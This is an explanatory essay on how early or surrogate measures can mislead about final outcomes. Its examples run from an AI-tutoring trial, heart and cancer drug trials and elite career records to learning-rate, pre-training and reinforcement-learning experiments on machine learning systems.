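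The content of the tests may matter too. A child who reads better at the end of the year can use that skill in every later subject, so a reading test measures much of what later learning requires. A calculus student, though, can pass by recognising standard problems and then struggle to use the ideas in an aeronautics course. Advance knowledge of the exam doesn't by itself explain the difference, since schoolteachers also often know what high-stakes tests will cover, as Carrell and West point out.

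Incentives attached to test scores could also change the result. If a school starts paying bonuses for high scores, teachers have a reason to spend more time on coaching, and if some respond more than others, m will vary more. An early measure that identified good teachers before the bonuses might then stop doing so. Carrell and West mention a remedy proposed by Barlevy and Neal, which is to write entirely new questions for every test so that teachers can't coach pupils on old ones.

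The studies also measured different long-run outcomes. Chetty and colleagues looked at earnings and other adult outcomes, while Carrell and West looked at grades in later technical courses. A teacher might improve one without the other, for instance by teaching persistence instead of mathematics.

### AI help with school mathematics

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested whether help from an AI system improves students' learning or only the work they produce while they have it. Their randomised trial involved nearly a thousand students in about 50 classes at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

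Each class had four 90-minute sessions. A teacher first reviewed a topic, then students worked on practice problems, and finally they took an exam without books, notes or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period:

- **Control.** Students used their textbooks and notes.
- **GPT Base.** Students also had a chat program, similar to ChatGPT, that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. Its instructions were to help them solve the problem.
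- **GPT Tutor.** Students had the same chat program with safeguards. Its instructions contained the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and told it to give hints without giving away the full answer.

The independent graders did not know the students. Bastani and colleagues adjusted the results for students' previous grades and for differences between teachers, graders, sessions and year groups. Adding the estimated effects to the control group's averages gives these scores.

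| Condition | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

Compared with the control group, students with GPT Base did 48% better in practice and 17% worse in the exam. Students with GPT Tutor did 127% better in practice and almost the same in the exam. Without adjustments, the drop in exam scores with GPT Base is 3.5 percentage points instead of 5.4, but it is still statistically significant.

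How well practice scores predicted exam results depended on which groups were compared. The practice scores correctly ranked GPT Tutor above GPT Base, but they ranked GPT Base and the control group in the wrong order. They also showed a large difference between GPT Tutor and the control group that had disappeared by the exam. A teacher relying only on practice scores would therefore have chosen correctly between the two programs but made the wrong decision about whether to introduce GPT Base at all.

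Two results suggest that students were copying GPT Base's answers rather than learning incorrect methods from it. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, but the loss in exam scores was no larger on questions matching the problems where it most often reasoned incorrectly. Its arithmetic slips also reduced practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although students who followed the working should have caught more of the slips.

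Students' messages support this explanation. Students using GPT Base mostly asked for the answer or pasted in the question. Practice scores counted towards their grades, which gave them a reason to do so. Students using GPT Tutor sent more messages per problem, and by the fourth session their most common opening message was an attempted answer. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor had the correct solutions and withheld them from students, so the trial can't completely separate the two effects. The evidence of copying suggests that withholding the answers mattered more.

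Students with GPT Base did worse in the exam but did not report learning less or performing worse than the control group. Students with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam, but they had not. This resembles the gap between performance and learning in the memory experiments, where students were also most confident about methods that made practice easier.

Each program also narrowed the spread of scores within a class during practice, but not in the exam. A teacher looking at the practice work might therefore have wrongly concluded that the weaker students were catching up.

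The exam came at the end of the same session, so the trial measured what students could do without help that day. It did not measure what they remembered months later or the effects of using such programs every day for years. GPT-4 also made mistakes on school mathematics that newer models rarely make. A student who copies from a newer model would probably get even higher practice scores, and those scores would be weaker evidence of learning.

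### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, a treatment improved an early measure but made the final outcome worse. Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Doctors had good reasons to think that suppressing these beats would save lives, because survivors who had them often were more likely to die suddenly, and many sudden deaths result from a dangerous rhythm in the ventricles. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats very effectively, but no large trial had yet tested whether patients who took them lived longer.

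Echt and colleagues (1991) reported the results in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. Every patient first tried a drug, and only those whose extra heartbeats it suppressed were randomised. The trial therefore tested the drugs in patients for whom they seemed to work. The researchers followed 1,498 patients for an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
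|---|---|---|
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate, causing about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths were from the kind of rhythm problem the drugs were supposed to prevent. Both drugs slow the electrical signals that coordinate the heartbeat, and in a damaged heart this can trigger a fatal rhythm. In the earlier equation, total effect = a·b + d, the drugs had a large effect a on the extra beats, but the direct harm d outweighed any benefit from suppressing them. The trial can't show whether suppressing the beats had any benefit, because it measured only the drugs' total effect.

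An individual doctor could hardly have discovered this from experience. Among 20 such patients, the expected number of deaths in ten months was 0.7 without the drugs and 1.7 with them. One extra death among people who have had heart attacks would not have seemed unusual. The doctor would also have seen evidence on nearly every heart recording that the drugs were working.

Comparing treated patients with one another could have made the drugs look even better. *Association Between Ease of Suppression of Ventricular Arrhythmia and Survival* (Goldstein et al., 1995) found that trial patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress were less likely to die of rhythm problems. A good response to the drug was a sign of a healthier heart, but continuing to take the drug still increased the risk of death. Only the comparison with placebo could separate the drug's effect from the patients' underlying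 health.

### Cancer drugs approved on early measures

The heart trial shows that a trusted surrogate can fail badly, but not how often surrogates fail. Cancer drugs offer broader evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease if it improves a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. For cancer drugs, the surrogate is often the share of patients whose tumours shrink. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit.

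*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, each with more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%). The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, so at least nine of those had shown neither benefit. Ten had been withdrawn, and seven still had no final decision.

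These figures don't mean that the drugs harmed patients or had no benefit in the other 57% of uses, because some confirmatory trials had not finished. A trial may also record too few deaths to detect a modest improvement in survival, and patients in the comparison group may switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which makes the groups' survival more similar. But some drugs may shrink tumours without helping patients live longer or feel better.

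A drug with an unconfirmed benefit may help, do nothing or do harm. Showing a reversal requires evidence that treated patients do worse on the outcome that matters. Such evidence exists for erythropoiesis-stimulating agents in cancer patients with anaemia. These drugs raise haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and reduce the need for transfusions. But *Recombinant Human Erythropoiesis-Stimulating Agents and Mortality in Patients with Cancer* (Bohlius et al., 2009) combined data on 13,933 patients from 53 randomised trials and found that the drugs increased the death rate during the trials by 17%.

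## Career records: do early stars become the best adults?

No experiment can follow thousands of children from their first lessons to Olympic medals and Nobel Prizes. Evidence on whether early stars become the best adults therefore comes mostly from career records. These records measure real achievement over decades, but nobody assigned the people in them to start early or late, and many cover only people who succeeded.

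Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, combined 19 datasets covering 34,839 adults who reached the international top in sport, science, classical music, chess and other fields. They report that outstanding young performers and outstanding adults are mostly different people, which is true but less surprising than it sounds. They also report that among the very best adults, those who rose highest had tended to do worse than their peers when young. This second finding would be a real reversal, but critics argue that it is a selection effect, caused by who got into the samples.

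### Why the two groups are nearly 90% different

The figures for sport come from an earlier meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of others, with more than 50,000 athletes. Of the juniors who competed internationally in their teens, 18% later did so as seniors. Of the international seniors, 28% had competed internationally as juniors. Güllich and colleagues combine the two percentages into one measure, the share of everyone in either group who belonged to both. If p is the first percentage and q the second, their formula simplifies to

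overlap = 1/(1/p + 1/q − 1).

If 100 athletes reached international level as both juniors and seniors, and they make up 18% of the international juniors and 28% of the international seniors, then there are about 556 juniors and 357 seniors. Counting everyone once gives 556 + 357 − 100 = 813 people. The 100 in both groups are 12% of this total, and the "nearly 90%" are the other 88%, who reached international level at only one age.

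This figure measures how much the groups of successful juniors and successful seniors differ, but the headline of Sport for Life's *90% of Elite Youth Performers Never Become Elite Adults* presents it as the share of young stars who fail. That share is 82% for international juniors. The overlap measure is strict. If half of the juniors succeeded as seniors, and half of the seniors had been successful juniors, the groups would still be 67% different.

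Even when early performance strongly predicts adult performance, the best children and the best adults are mostly different people. If scores at both ages were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6, only about 19% of the top 1% of children would be in the top 1% of adults. Of all the people in either group, about 90% would be in only one. *Why the tails come apart*, an essay on this pattern, gives examples from sport. Height helps in basketball, yet thousands of American men who are taller than the average National Basketball Association (NBA) player are not in the league. The fastest servers in tennis are not the best players of their time. Other factors also matter, and the people who are most extreme on one factor are rarely the most extreme on all the others.

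Güllich and colleagues find similar figures elsewhere. The world's top ten chess players under 14 and the later adult top ten are nearly 90% different, as are top secondary school pupils and top university students. The top 1% of children on cognitive tests and the top 5% of adult earners are 99% different, but this figure is hard to interpret because the second group is five times the size of the first. The groups would be 80% different even if every one of those children became a top earner, and about 99% different if test scores had nothing to do with earnings.

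In the same article, Güllich and colleagues report that athletes who reach international junior championships are about 49 times as likely as all other athletes to reach international senior championships. The two findings are compatible, as shown by an invented population of 100,000 young athletes that reproduces all the percentages for sport given so far.

| | Reached senior international level | Did not | Total |
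|---|---|---|---|
| International juniors | 171 | 779 | 950 |
| All other young athletes | 440 | 98,610 | 99,050 |

The figure of 49 is a ratio of odds, which are successes divided by failures. The odds are 171/779, or 0.22, for the juniors and 440/98,610, or 0.0045, for the rest. The juniors' probability of success is about 40 times as high (18% against 0.44%). Yet 72% of the successful seniors come from the rest, because that group is about a hundred times larger. So early success is a very good sign in an individual athlete, even though most successful seniors didn't have it.

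### The very best compared with the next best

Young stars have by far the best chances of becoming the best adults, so none of this is a reversal. The evidence for a reversal comes from comparing the best adults with adults just below them.

In chess, Güllich and colleagues compared 15 players who had ranked in the world's top three between April 2015 and March 2024 with nine who had ranked fourth to tenth. The top-three players' ratings averaged 48 points higher at their peak but 62 points lower at age 14. Under the rating formula, a player with a 62-point lead should take about 59% of the points in a match. The players in this comparison were also all extraordinary. Güllich and colleagues name the former world champion Viswanathan Anand as a player who seemed less remarkable when young, but a reader commenting on the literary blog The Common Reader objected that Anand was India's adult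 champion at 16 and a grandmaster at 18.

The samples in sport and science are larger. In records of athletes from age 14 to 22, the 508 who became world-class performed worse at first than the 420 who never rose above national level, but later overtook them. In the 28 years before their prize or nomination, 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry likewise started with less citation impact than 1,595 nominees who never won, then overtook them. In Germany, 45 Nobel laureates had been less likely to win a scholarship as students than 307 winners of the country's highest science award, and had taken longer to become professors.

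The practice histories associated with success also reverse between junior and adult level. The better junior athletes had started their main sport earlier, joined talent programmes earlier, practised that sport more and practised other sports less. World-class adults differed from national-class adults in the opposite direction on all four points. On average, the world-class athletes had played two other sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence. They had practised other sports more than national-class athletes had, by about half a standard deviation. If the amounts are normally distributed, a randomly chosen world-class athlete had done more of this practice than a randomly chosen national-class athlete about 64% of the time. This is a clear tendency, but many world-class athletes did not fit it.

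Güllich and colleagues propose three explanations:

- **Search and match.** People who try several disciplines are more likely to find the one that suits them best.
- **Enhanced learning capital.** Varied practice teaches people to adapt to new tasks and teaching methods, and shows them which ways of learning work for them, so they learn more from later training.
- **Limited risks.** People who specialise less when young are less likely to burn out, suffer overuse injuries or get stuck in a discipline they have stopped enjoying.

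All three explanations are plausible, and they lead to different predictions. If matching explains the pattern, the benefit should go mainly to people who changed discipline after trying others. If learning capital explains it, a child who never considered leaving the violin should still gain from studying the flute. If limited risks explain it, specialists who avoid injury and burnout should do as well as anyone. The career comparisons do not distinguish between these explanations. They also can't rule out that slow early progress is partly a by-product of starting late, since Güllich and colleagues note that slower progress, less specialised practice and more varied practice tend to go together.

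### The selection criticism

Critics quickly raised the more basic objection that the pattern could result from how people were selected. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) posed this as a question and added that short players seem to do well in the NBA. A short player needs exceptional skill to get into the league, while a very tall one can get in with less. Height and skill can therefore be negatively correlated among NBA players even if they are unrelated in everyone else, but that wouldn't mean growing taller makes people worse at basketball. League membership is what statisticians call a collider, a variable that two others both affect, and selecting people by a collider can create or reverse a correlation.

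The epidemiologist Michel Nivard applied this to early and adult performance. In a passage reproduced in Punditokraterne's Danish blog post *Selektions bias*, he writes that the two are positively correlated in the population, and that the negative slope among elite performers is "the mechanical consequence of selection". The computer scientist Alex Dimakis made the same argument, and added that the early and adult elites are mostly different people because many more young people are outside the early elite than in it.

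A worked example shows how strong the effect can be. Let the early score X and the adult score Y each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.5. Write S for their sum and D for their difference, X − Y. The correlation between X and Y is then

r = [Var(S) − Var(D)] / [Var(S) + Var(D)].

In the whole population, Var(S) is 3 and Var(D) is 1, so the correlation is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.5. Among the 1% of people with the highest sums, the sums are close together, so Var(S) falls to about 0.29. For normally distributed scores, S and D are independent, so Var(D) is still 1. The correlation in this group is therefore (0.29 − 1)/(0.29 + 1), or about −0.55. Selection alone makes the correlation negative, but someone studying only this group would conclude that early success goes with weaker adult performance.

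The result depends on the selection rule. Keep the top 1% by adult score alone, and Var(Y) falls to about 0.097. The early score is half the adult score plus independent variation with a variance of 0.75, so

r = 0.5·√0.097 / √(0.25·0.097 + 0.75) ≈ 0.18.

The correlation is much weaker but still positive. Selecting people by adult score alone doesn't change the average early score at any given adult level. In this population, adults who score 3 had an average early score of 1.5, and those who score 2.5 had an average of 1.25, whether or not the sample includes adults with lower scores. So if a complete sample of world-class adults has a lower average early score than a complete sample of national-class adults, that difference exists in the population.

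One critic in The Common Reader's comments accepted this point and wrote that starting from elite adults and looking back at their early results would avoid the problem. But Güllich and colleagues did something close to this when they compared adults at different levels.

### Which selection rule fits which dataset

The chess comparison selects players by adult ranking, so it resembles the rule that gives +0.18. The simple version of the criticism does not explain the comparison's negative result, but chance could. If ratings at 14 among such players have a standard deviation of 150 points, the standard error of the difference between groups of 15 and 9 is 150·√(1/15 + 1/9), or about 63 points, which is as large as the gap. The players also come from different generations, and a 14-year-old's rating depends partly on how many rated tournaments were available at the time.

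The athletics comparison is harder to dismiss as chance because it covers 928 people, and it sorts them by adult level. But the meta-analysis behind it draws on many studies, and any that recruited national-class adults through squads or training centres may have included athletes who got their places by doing well as juniors. Early results would then help athletes enter the national-class sample, which moves the comparison towards the rule that gives −0.55.

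The Nobel comparison is probably the most vulnerable to this problem. Nominators know a scientist's whole career. If a brilliant early record can earn a nomination but the prize requires a major discovery, many nominees who never win will have unusually strong early records. Nominees who never win would then have better early records than laureates, even if early success never harmed anyone's later work.

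The overlap percentages combine people selected for their early results with people selected for their adult results. Calculating a correlation across the two groups would produce a strongly negative one, for the reason Nivard gives. But the "nearly 90%" is a share of people, not a correlation, so this criticism does not affect it.

Güllich and colleagues anticipated two statistical objections, restriction of range and regression to the mean. Restriction of range weakens a correlation when everyone in the sample has similar scores. *Right-Tail Range Restriction* discusses a well-known case in which researchers found little relation between cognitive ability and skill among experts and concluded that ability plays no part in becoming an expert. Regression to the mean is the tendency of early leaders to fall back towards the average. Güllich and colleagues argue that neither effect would produce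 a negative association between early and peak performance, or make the predictors of the two point in opposite directions.

They are right about both. In the example, restricting the range of adult scores shrinks the correlation from 0.5 to 0.18 without changing its sign, and regression to the mean can't reverse the sign either. But this does not answer Nivard's objection, which is about a filter that depends on early and adult results together. Such a filter does produce negative correlations.

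The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* develops the objection with simulations and long-run data from chess and athletics. It shows that selection alone can make a predictor that helps early in development seem weaker or even harmful among world-class adults. The size of this distortion depends strongly on who remains in the sample and how narrowly the researcher defines "elite". Weak positive and weak negative effects can also look the same in samples of successful people, which is a problem for comparisons that rest on differences of half a standard deviation or less.

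The critics have shown that selection can produce the pattern, and that nobody should treat it as evidence that early success holds people back. Whether selection did produce it in the comparisons that sort people by adult level is still unproven. The simplest version of the critics' argument predicts a weak positive correlation in those comparisons, but Güllich and colleagues found a negative one.

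### Dropout and different routes to the top

The selection argument could still hold because of dropout, which filters people by early results long before anyone collects a sample of adults. *Annual Athlete Turnover of 36% in Olympic Talent Promotion Programs*, a 2026 meta-analysis, indicates the scale of this filtering. If 36% of members leave each year, and all are equally likely to leave, only about a quarter remain after three years. *Predictive judgment, continuity baselines, and earned deference in elite sport selection* points out that an athlete who loses a place early may never get the training that would have shown whether the decision was right. In the two-settings framework, this is the personnel manager's problem of never seeing how rejected applicants would have performed.

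Suppose that adult performance is Y = 0.5X + U, where X is the early score and U is later improvement. X and U are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1. Coaches can see signs of U in training and keep the 10% of children with the highest X + U. Each extra early point still adds half a point to a person's adult score. But the correlation between early and adult scores is 0.45 among all the children and −0.29 among those who stay, because children with weak early scores stayed only if they were improving fast.

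| Adult score | Average early score, all children | Average early score, those who stayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The table also shows that the reversal appears among athletes with modest adult results and disappears at the top, because almost anyone capable of an adult score of 3 would have passed the coaches' filter. Dropout could therefore explain why good adults were less impressive as children than mediocre ones who also stayed in the sport. It could explain a difference between the world's top three and the rest of the top ten only if the filter were so strict that even future champions often failed it. That is possible in sports with few places, but it needs evidence.

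The reversal at the top could also be real if people reach the top by different routes. Suppose that half of all children specialise early, and their adult scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The other half try several disciplines, and their adult scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, because some find an ideal match and others never settle on a discipline. Specialists then make up 69% of the people with an adult score of 2 but only 37% of those with a score of 4. If specialists also do better as children, better early performance will predict better adult performance across most of the range but worse adult performance at the very top.

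Physical growth is a second well-documented reason that early results can mislead. According to *Annual Athlete Turnover of 36%*, programmes that pick the best youth athletes favour those who reach puberty early, those born early in their age group's year, and those who have already practised the sport a lot. All three raise junior results, but the advantages shrink or reverse by adulthood. *Selection of the Extremes*, a study of male ice hockey players, found that selection for the under-16 national team favoured boys born early in the year, especially if they also matured early. Players who matured later were more likely to reach the National Hockey League.

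The early measure misleads here for an obvious reason. A 15-year-old who has finished growing beats smaller boys partly through size, and he loses that advantage when they catch up. Selection could also explain some of the later maturers' success, since a small boy has to be more skilful to hold a place among bigger ones. Either way, a coach could act on this finding by comparing boys at the same stage of growth. No difference this obvious separates the early careers of Nobel laureates from those of other eminent physicists.

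### Predicting who will excel and advising how to train

Güllich and colleagues write that early top performance "is not a sensible selection criterion" for finding people who could become world-class. They suggest looking instead for young people with above-average but not top results, considerable but not excessive practice in their own discipline, and considerable practice in other disciplines.

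Güllich and colleagues' own figures support choosing international juniors when a programme has few places. In their invented population of 100,000, a programme that admitted the 950 international juniors would include 171 future senior internationals. One that admitted 950 of the others at random would include about four. A better rule for choosing among the others would help, but it would have to be very accurate to match the juniors' success rate. Even if all 440 late developers were among 10,000 athletes just below the top, only 4.4% of that group would succeed, compared with 18% of the international juniors. Güllich and colleagues don't report how often young people who fit their suggested profile reach the top, and the case for the profile depends on that number.

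The 18% reflects more than potential, though, because international juniors get better coaching, more money and stronger opponents, and some of their later success must come from these advantages. The gap might shrink if a federation gave other children the same support. The figures support using early results to fill scarce places, but also keeping a way in for people who improve later, who make up 72% of senior internationals.

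Advice about training needs evidence that the training itself has an effect, whereas a predictor can be useful for choosing people whether or not it causes their success. Güllich and colleagues recommend that a football coach encourage young players to spend two sessions a week on another sport, and that a piano teacher suggest a second instrument. None of their 19 datasets comes from an experiment that assigned children to one discipline or several. Children who can play three sports for nine years may be more athletic, have richer parents or live near better facilities. If natural athletes are invited into more sports and win more medals because they are good at everything, a less gifted child who copied their schedule would gain nothing.

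The recommendation also does not mean that practice in the main discipline is useless. Scientific American's *Here's how much practice you need to become the best* reports that the researchers still think future grandmasters and Wimbledon champions have to practise and put in effort. World-class and national-class athletes have both practised far more than most people, so comparing them can't show what would happen to someone who practised very little. *Not All Practice Is Created Equal*, which followed 44,213 players on Chess.com, found that deliberate practice improved ratings much more efficiently than playing games, which took up more than 90% of the players' time. These were mostly ordinary players, and they chose how to practise. But the study tracked how the same people improved, which is closer to what a learner wants to know than a comparison of champions with runners-up.

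Whether early specialisation is better also depends on whether the training aims to raise the average adult score or to produce exceptional adults. If the route itself causes the difference in the two-route example, specialising raises a child's expected adult score by one point but lowers the chance of a score above 4 from 0.38% to 0.13%.

 A child who wants to play well and a federation that wants one gold medal would then have good reasons to prefer different training.

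## Experiments on training machine learning systems

Career records leave out people who quit early, so nobody can tell how those people would have done. Machine learning researchers can avoid this problem by training the same system many times, changing one setting at a time, and running every version to the end, including those that start badly. They can also save copies of a system during training, called checkpoints, and compare their scores with the final system's score. Repeating a run with different random starting values shows how much of a difference between versions is due to chance.

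The main obstacle is cost, because developers can rarely afford to train their largest models more than once. They therefore choose methods based on small or short runs. If those early results are misleading, developers may find out only after paying for the full run. They may not find out even then, because nobody trains the rejected alternatives at full scale.

### Two older demonstrations

Well before today's language models, researchers showed that early scores could mislead a training process. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) used simulated evolution to breed small neural networks that steered a robot through a maze. In one version, they bred the networks whose robots finished closest to the goal. In another, which they call novelty search, they bred the networks whose robots finished far from where earlier robots had finished, regardless of how close they came to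 the goal.

The harder of two mazes had dead ends near the goal, while the correct route first led away from it. When robots were selected for closeness to the goal, a robot that had learned half of the route scored worse than one stuck in a dead end, and was removed. Only 3 of 40 runs with this method solved the maze, about the same as with random selection (4 of 40), compared with 39 of 40 for novelty search.

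Novelty search did not work everywhere. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, it solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for search that rewarded closeness to the goal. Without those walls, robots could end up somewhere new by wandering off into empty space, without learning anything about the maze.

Most neural networks learn by making many small adjustments that reduce the loss, a measure of their error. The learning rate sets the size of these adjustments. Developers often want to choose it using short trial runs, but Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) found in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* that the rates that perform best in short runs are much too low for long ones.

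Short trials can favor learning rates that are too low for longer training because the loss is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. Each adjustment is noisy because it uses a small random sample of the data. In the steep directions, a high rate makes the network jump around the best value, so lowering the rate reduces the loss almost at once. In the flat directions, progress is slow and needs a high rate. A short trial therefore shows the benefit of a low rate in the steep directions but little of the progress lost in the flat ones.

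A network with only two adjustable numbers, u and v, is enough to show the effect. Let the loss be

½u² + ½·0.01·v²,

with u starting at 1 and v at 20, so that the loss starts at 2.5. With a learning rate of α, each step moves u a fraction α of the way towards a random target that averages zero and has a variance of 1. It moves v a fraction 0.01·α of the way towards zero. The average losses are then as follows.

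| Learning rate | Loss after 10 steps | Loss after 220 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 2.04 | 1.31 |
| 1 throughout | 2.14 | 0.52 |
| 1 for 200 steps, then 0.1 | 2.14 | 0.07 |

The low learning rate is ahead after 10 steps but far behind after 220. The best plan is to keep the rate high until v is nearly zero, and only then lower it to reduce the noise in u.

Wu and colleagues ran a similar test with 1,000 adjustable numbers. Choosing the learning rate at every step to minimise the loss one step later gave a final loss of 63.86, while a schedule planned for all 250 steps gave 4.25. They also trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. After 20,000 steps, the training loss from a schedule tuned on 100-step runs was more than 1,000 times the loss from a schedule tuned on the full length, although the gap in recognition errors was less drastic.

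In the same analysis, short trials are safe if the adjustments contain no noise or if the loss is equally steep in every direction, because the choice that looks best one step ahead is then also the best in the long run. Wu and colleagues expected most neural network training to meet neither condition.

Newer work suggests that the problem is still common but not universal. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026), a guide to training algorithms, warns that the algorithms' rankings can reverse late in training and advises comparing them at several training lengths, including the one that will actually be used. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) tested settings for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. For models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the setting that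 finished best was already ahead after about 20% of the run. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the setting that finished best did not take the lead until about 70% of the way through.

### Longer initial training and worse final models

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection, and post-training then adapts it to a purpose such as following instructions. Developers have often assumed that a model that scores better after pre-training will also be better after post-training.

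In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found cases where training a language model on more text made it perform worse after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. They took checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints trained on more text performed better.

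After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) did worse than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions and about 2% lower on several standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. It performed about as well as a checkpoint pre-trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining". That is a strong name for a loss of 2% or 3%, but the extra pre-training used a lot of computing and made the final model worse.

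These checkpoints all came from one run in which the learning rate gradually fell, so the longer-trained ones also had a lower final rate. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 million to 90 million parameters from scratch, on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the rate to zero in every run. They then either added random noise to the parameters or fine-tuned the models on tasks such as mathematics and code. For a given amount of noise or a given fine-tuning rate, models with longer pre-training lost more of what they had learned. The benefit of extra pre-training outweighed this greater loss at first, but eventually stopped doing so when the changes to the parameters were large enough.

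Their mathematical analysis gives a reason. In a simplified network, pre-training adds features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. If noise then disturbs the parameters, adding a feature of strength σ changes the average error by at least

σ·(k − σ),

where k depends on the size of the network and increases with the amount of noise. Suppose k is 0.5. A feature of strength 2 can reduce the error by up to 3 points, but a feature of strength 0.1 raises it by at least 0.04. The late features add little knowledge, and each one gives the noise something more to damage. In the terms used earlier for surrogates, pre-training improves the final model through its early score but also has a direct harmful effect that the score does not measure.

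Springer and colleagues did not find the reversal in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters, at least up to 3 trillion tokens of pre-training. When they fine-tuned OLMo-1B to handle images, its image scores kept improving with longer pre-training, although some of its other abilities got worse. Fine-tuning at a lower learning rate does less damage, but the model may also learn less.

Later work has found ways to reduce the problem. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested three changes to pre-training that make a model less sensitive to later adjustments, using more than 80 pre-training runs and 3,500 fine-tuning experiments. One change reduced forgetting by 80% when models learned code equally well, and the advantage grew with the amount of pre-training. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) instead changed the fine-tuning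 of OLMo-1B. Moving gradually from the old training goal to the new one, or mixing some pre-training text into the new data, reduced the harm from overtraining. So the amount of pre-training doesn't by itself determine whether the final model gets worse.

A developer can also measure how quickly a model improves in post-training. *No Second Run* (2026) found that scores after pre-training do not fully capture how checkpoints differ in post-training potential. For most models, the score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of post-training data. As in the earlier straight-line growth example, a model that starts lower but improves faster can reach a target score with less data.

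In other experiments, the early measure worked well. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the loss at the end of pre-training predicted performance after reinforcement learning better than it predicted performance after fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning came first. A low pre-training loss is therefore often a good sign, but it is less reliable for choosing between two checkpoints of a heavily trained small model.

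### Early gains and final ceilings in reinforcement learning

Many recent language models learned to solve hard problems through reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) compared methods for this kind of training, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). In most of their experiments, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, they tested it on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each.

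The share of correct answers, called the pass rate, followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here C is the computing used so far, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. M is the amount of computing at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. A method with a low M can therefore lead early but lose in the long run if its A is also low.

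Batch size, the number of answers the model produces before each adjustment, is a clear example. With a batch of 768, Khatri and colleagues estimated M at 2,542 GPU-hours, B at 1.92 and A at 0.610. With a batch of 2,048, they estimated M at 10,909 GPU-hours, B at 1.70 and A at 0.645. If we assume, for illustration, that both runs start at a pass rate of 30%, these curves give the following values.

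| GPU-hours | Batch of 768 | Batch of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 45% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 59% | 46% |
| 50,000 | 61% | 62% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 64% |

A developer who compared the two after 10,000 GPU-hours would see the option with the lower ceiling ahead by 13 points. Letting the model write longer answers also slowed early progress but raised the estimated ceiling, from 0.610 to 0.645. Three repeats of one method gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another, so this increase of 0.035 is probably real, though not large.

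The early part of a run can still be useful if the developer fits a curve to it instead of just comparing scores. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and closely predicted its results up to 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, they used the first 16,000 GPU-hours to predict results up to 45,000. In their other long runs, they usually fitted the first half and forecast the second.

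These forecasts depend on the shape of the curve. Khatri and colleagues fitted two curves to the first half of the longest run. A power law, the usual choice for pre-training, predicted a ceiling of 100%, while the S-shaped curve predicted 64.5%. The real pass rate levelled off near 65%. The researchers also had to leave roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit, because scores rose quickly in that period and did not yet follow the later pattern.

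Training can break down even after a smooth learning curve. One popular method became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. In runs with a batch size of 768, this usually happened once 10% to 15% of answers ran past the length limit. Developers can watch that share for signs of trouble while the pass rate still looks healthy.

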